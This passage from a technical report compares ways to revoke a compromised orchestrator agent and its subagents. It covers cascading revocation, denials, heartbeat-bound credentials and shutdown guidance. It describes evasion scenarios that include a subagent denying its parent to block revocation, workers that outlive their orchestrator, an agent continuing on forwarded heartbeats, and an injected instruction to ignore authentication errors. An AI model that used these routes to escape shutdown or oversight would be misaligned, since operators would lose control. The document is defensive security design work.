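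Both methods that catch X rely on a record of how X got its access. If X opened an account that anyone can open, no chain of grants connects it to P, and X escapes much as an AFS user could escape a denial by logging out. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and refusing any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it. The registry helps only if W can't add X to it. The agencies would also let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

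Suppose Q doesn't know about the halt and grants P access again. After either kind of revocation, P can go back to work. After a cascade, only P regains access, unless the system keeps dormant grants, in which case S1 and W regain it too. A denial keeps P out if it overrides later grants, but a denial in SQL Server may not. A denial on chains also has to name P itself. If it covers only the operator's grant to P, Q's grant restores access for P, S1 and W.

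The third complication is that a subagent can deny an agent above it. At time 65, P notices that S1 is misbehaving and prepares to revoke its access, but S1 denies P first. Under the 1997 model, P can then no longer change files or revoke S1. The operator may conclude that P has stopped and the problem is over, even though S1 and W continue.

A cascading revocation against P removes S1's access, the denial S1 issued and W's access together. A noncascading revocation leaves S1 running and its denial in force, but the operator becomes S1's grantor and can revoke its access directly. If the operator uses denials instead, S1's denial would still lock P out after the operator's own were removed. This would not happen if only the operator could issue denials.

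Finally, suppose an investigation clears P because the flaws came from a faulty software library. If P was denied access, lifting that single denial restores its access and its control over S1 and S2. After a cascade, someone has to reissue four grants in the right order. After a noncascading revocation, one new grant restores P's access, but the operator still manages S1 and S2. Giving S1 back to P is complicated because, under the timestamp rule, P's new grant to S1 would be too recent to support S1's earlier grant to W.

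Lifting a denial on every chain through P brings back the whole tree at once, including X. It also activates any grant that Q made to P while the denial was in force. Before lifting the denial, the operator should therefore ask for a list of everyone who would regain access.

| | Cascading revocation | Noncascading revocation | Denial on P alone | Denials by name | Denial on every chain through P |
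|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | P, S1, W | P | P | everyone the operator lists | P, S1, W |
| Q grants P access again | P returns | P returns | P stays out | P stays out | P stays out |
| W has started X | X loses access if its grant is on record | X keeps access | X keeps access | X keeps access until the operator finds it | X loses access if its chain is on record |
| Harm to work shared with Q | little, since S2 keeps Q's grant | none | none | S2 stops working for Q | little, since S2 keeps Q's grant |
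| Undoing it | four new grants | one new grant, but P no longer manages S1 and S2 | lift one denial | lift four denials | lift one denial, which restores the whole tree |
| Record of who authorized what | lost without a separate log | the operator replaces P | intact | intact | intact |

The denial on every chain does best in the table, but an operator whose services accept ordinary access tokens probably can't use it today.

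### What speaks for each method

Denial suits the first minutes of an incident, when the operator knows that something is wrong but not what. It takes one command, and a mistaken denial is easy to lift. It also preserves evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change their own memory, tools or code, recommends quarantining suspect material and recording where it came from before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy evidence. In the example, a cascade would delete the entries showing that P authorized S1 and that S1 authorized W. Preserving these entries matters much less if a separate log, which the agents can't edit, already holds every grant.

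The best argument for deletion is that a deleted grant can't come back into effect by accident. With denials, an operator can lift the wrong one, or lift the right one and reactivate a worker that everyone had forgotten. Deletion also works at services that don't check for denials, because they refuse any request without a grant by default.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) goes further and argues for removing a compromised agent's identity altogether. If a company only revokes the agent, other systems may still have it registered and trust it. The paper recommends deleting the agent from every access list and either transferring or shutting down whatever it owns.

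However, deletion has less of an advantage among agents than in a single database. If W holds a token, as in AWS or Entra, services may accept it until it expires or they are notified of the deletion, so deletion depends on those services just as a denial does.

Reassignment is the right choice when the operator wants to replace P and keep its subagents working. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) has a related rule for shutting down agents under test, which requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops if a service must continue. The operator could authorize a new orchestrator, R, let R make grants to S1 and S2, and then revoke P with cascade. S1 and S2 would keep their access without interruption. W would lose its access under System R's timestamp rule, because S1 authorized W before R made its grant to S1, but would keep it in newer systems that check only for a path. A noncascading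 revocation would preserve W's access in either case, but would put the operator in charge instead of R.

Changing the grantor leaves the subagents' instructions in place. S1 is still doing whatever P told it to do, which may include installing the flawed patches. R therefore has to review the jobs as well as the grants, and the subagents should probably wait until it has done so.

### Denying first and deleting after review

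The operator doesn't have to choose only one method. A sensible sequence would be:

1. Deny every chain through P. If the services can't check chains, deny P and its known subagents by name, from the top down.
2. Copy the grants, the task records and the list of issued credentials to a log that no agent can change.
3. Decide which subagents should continue, and give them new grants from the operator or a replacement orchestrator.
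4. Revoke P's right with cascade while the denial is still in force.
5. Keep the denial on P for as long as someone might grant it access again.

With a denial on chains, the operator can release agents one at a time in the third step. A grant from the operator to S1 creates a chain that does not pass through P, so S1 can work again immediately. In a system that ignores timestamps, W and X can also work again, because their authority comes through S1. The operator should therefore check W and X before releasing S1.

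The fourth step has to come before anyone lifts the denial, or unreviewed agents will regain access in between. The cascade doesn't delete the denial, because the denial rests on the operator's authority, not P's.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation in an agent's record, which can be registered, active, suspended or retired. Separate states keep people from confusing revocation with deletion and preserve the records that auditors need. P would be suspended after the first step and retired after the fourth.

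This approach depends on someone completing the review, which is easy to postpone once P has stopped causing trouble. A company could accumulate hundreds of suspended agents whose grants would all work again if someone lifted the wrong denial. A deadline for each review would help.

The review also has to cover more than permissions. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists memories, summaries, skills, cached plans and shared files among the things that may need correcting, but notes that existing studies motivate this requirement without proving it. S2 could have stored a bad instruction from P and might follow it later while working for Q, which neither a cascade nor a denial on chains would prevent.

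### Credentials that must be renewed

Access can also end without anyone receiving a command. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that work only while the parent agent keeps renewing them. The parent regularly issues a "heartbeat", a short signed message containing the current time period. A subagent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the parent's signature with a stored public key and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, so it doesn't have to contact anyone.

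If the parent stops, its subagents lose access after at most

W_max + Δ + ε,

where W_max is the greatest age that services accept, Δ is the time between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30, the limit is 40 seconds plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds and describes this as 90 times better than OAuth, a common standard for access tokens. That comparison assumes tokens that last an hour. Against certificates that last five minutes, the improvement is about sevenfold.

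In one experiment, Deochake killed the orchestrator of five workers that ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini and were making continuous tool calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, a worker received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying as instructed, but the services refused all ten attempts. In a third test, Deochake killed the root of a four-level hierarchy, and all 48 agents below it lost access within 16 seconds.

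Forty-eight calls could still do a lot of damage if each one changed a file. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) considers credentials that expire after a set number of operations, which limits the harm no matter how fast an agent works. In one simulation, an attacker took over a payment agent, with authority passing from a user through three agents in a row. Even when the system sent revocations immediately, about 15 operations still went through on average. Three agents would perform roughly that many in the ten time steps a message took to arrive, if each acted in about half of them.

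In the P and Q example, if P's process stops, S1 loses access automatically because it no longer receives P's heartbeats. W should lose access too, but only if the service checks a heartbeat at every level, since S1 may still be running and sending heartbeats to W. Deochake prints a procedure that checks only the immediate parent, but also says the number of signatures to verify grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which implies a check at each level.

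S2 needs a credential from each orchestrator, P and Q, because each credential belongs to a single parent. If S2 has only the one from P, it stops when P does, and Q loses its help. The credential from Q keeps working after P stops.

Halting P is harder if its process keeps running after being told to stop. The operator can withhold the heartbeat P needs, which Deochake offers as a way to revoke one child without affecting its siblings. But a heartbeat identifies only the parent and the time period, so Q receives the same one. Under the printed procedure, P could keep working if Q forwarded its heartbeat. This would be more likely if agents passed heartbeats to each other, which is one of the suggested ways to distribute them.

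The method also stops agents that have done nothing wrong. If P loses its network connection for 40 seconds, all its subagents lose access. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Sending three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%, but a subagent can also use those heartbeats after its parent has stopped. Anyone who steals the key that signs P's heartbeats can keep the subagents running until every service stops trusting the key.

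Expiry leaves the credentials in place, so it resembles a denial more than a deletion. If P restarts and sends heartbeats again, S1 and W regain access without review. An operator who halted P on purpose therefore still has to revoke something.

### Guidance on subagents whose parent has stopped

The most direct official guidance comes from Australia. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Australian government funded, describe subagents that keep running unseen after their supervisor has stopped. They regard this as a failure to manage the agents' identities and lifecycles, and recommend three controls:

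- An orchestrator that shuts down should signal its subagents to shut down too.
- Every agent should have a time limit, so that it stops by itself if it loses its parent.
- The platform should cap how many subagents can run at once and how much they can use.

The time limit matters because the first control relies on the orchestrator, P, to send the signal, and P may never send it if it has crashed or an attacker controls it. Reid and colleagues add that a revocation must interrupt agents mid-task.

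Applied literally to the example, a recursive shutdown would stop S2 while Q still needs it. In VERA's requirements, however, Liu and colleagues insist that an agent with another path to a root must stay active. The two rules can be compatible if the signal ends P's jobs rather than the agents doing them. S2 would then drop its work for P and continue with Q's, while S1 and W, which have no other source of authority, would shut down completely.

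The six cybersecurity agencies give no explicit rule for the subagents of a stopped parent. They recommend a new authorization check for each request and credentials that expire when a job is complete. Both would limit what orphaned subagents can do. The agencies also tell organizations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, which fits a denial followed by a review better than immediate deletion.

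*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for contracts that govern AI agents. Revoking an agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of subagents further down the chain. The revocation document would also determine the legal status of anything an agent tried afterwards, whichever technical control was used to stop it. If W changed a file after the revocation, the parties could at least agree on whether W had authority to do so. Such a contract would need an explicit exception for S2's grant from Q, or a way to show that S2's credential from Q does not derive from P.

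### Removing access and stopping computation

W's process may keep running after W loses its access. It can still use computing time, pass on what it has read, and call services that don't check for revocation. Killing the process doesn't cancel W's credential, which another program may have copied, so the operator has to deal with both the process and the credential. Zhu and Wang likewise distinguish the end of a root's authority from the end of all activity.

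Cancelling a computation does not reliably stop it. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls built into several agent frameworks. A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate, can cancel only one task at a time, so an operator who wants to stop everything has to list the tasks and cancel each one. The protocol does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. In OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's AutoGen, cancellation can interrupt tools that run asynchronously, handing back control while they wait. It doesn't interrupt tools that run straight through, so an upload that one of them has started may well finish.

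Khan found that the result can depend on the programming language. The same asynchronous tool stopped cleanly in Python but completed its action after cancellation in Node, which runs JavaScript. In Python, the action also continued after cancellation if the tool ran on a separate thread. An operator who presses "cancel" usually can't see these details.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues new credentials when an environment restarts and invalidates the old ones. Deleting an environment cuts off the program that supervises it, so a frozen agent can't resume.

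The operator should usually remove access before killing any processes. If the operator kills P's process first, S1 and W can keep changing files while the operator looks for them. Once the repository refuses their requests, the operator has more time to find and stop them, although half-finished work may need repair.

Even earlier, the operator may have to disable tasks that halting P would trigger. *Safe AI Evaluation* describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. If P sends such a signal, halting P would start the task. To find such triggers, the operator needs records of everything each agent has started, scheduled or delegated, including the permissions involved. With heartbeat credentials, a missing signal is harmless because it only removes access.

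None of this removes the flawed patches that P has already put in the repository. S2 may have built on them while working for Q, and other companies may have installed them. In the frameworks it compared, *Airlock* found no built-in control that traces which agents have used a bad output, so the operator would have to find the affected work another way.
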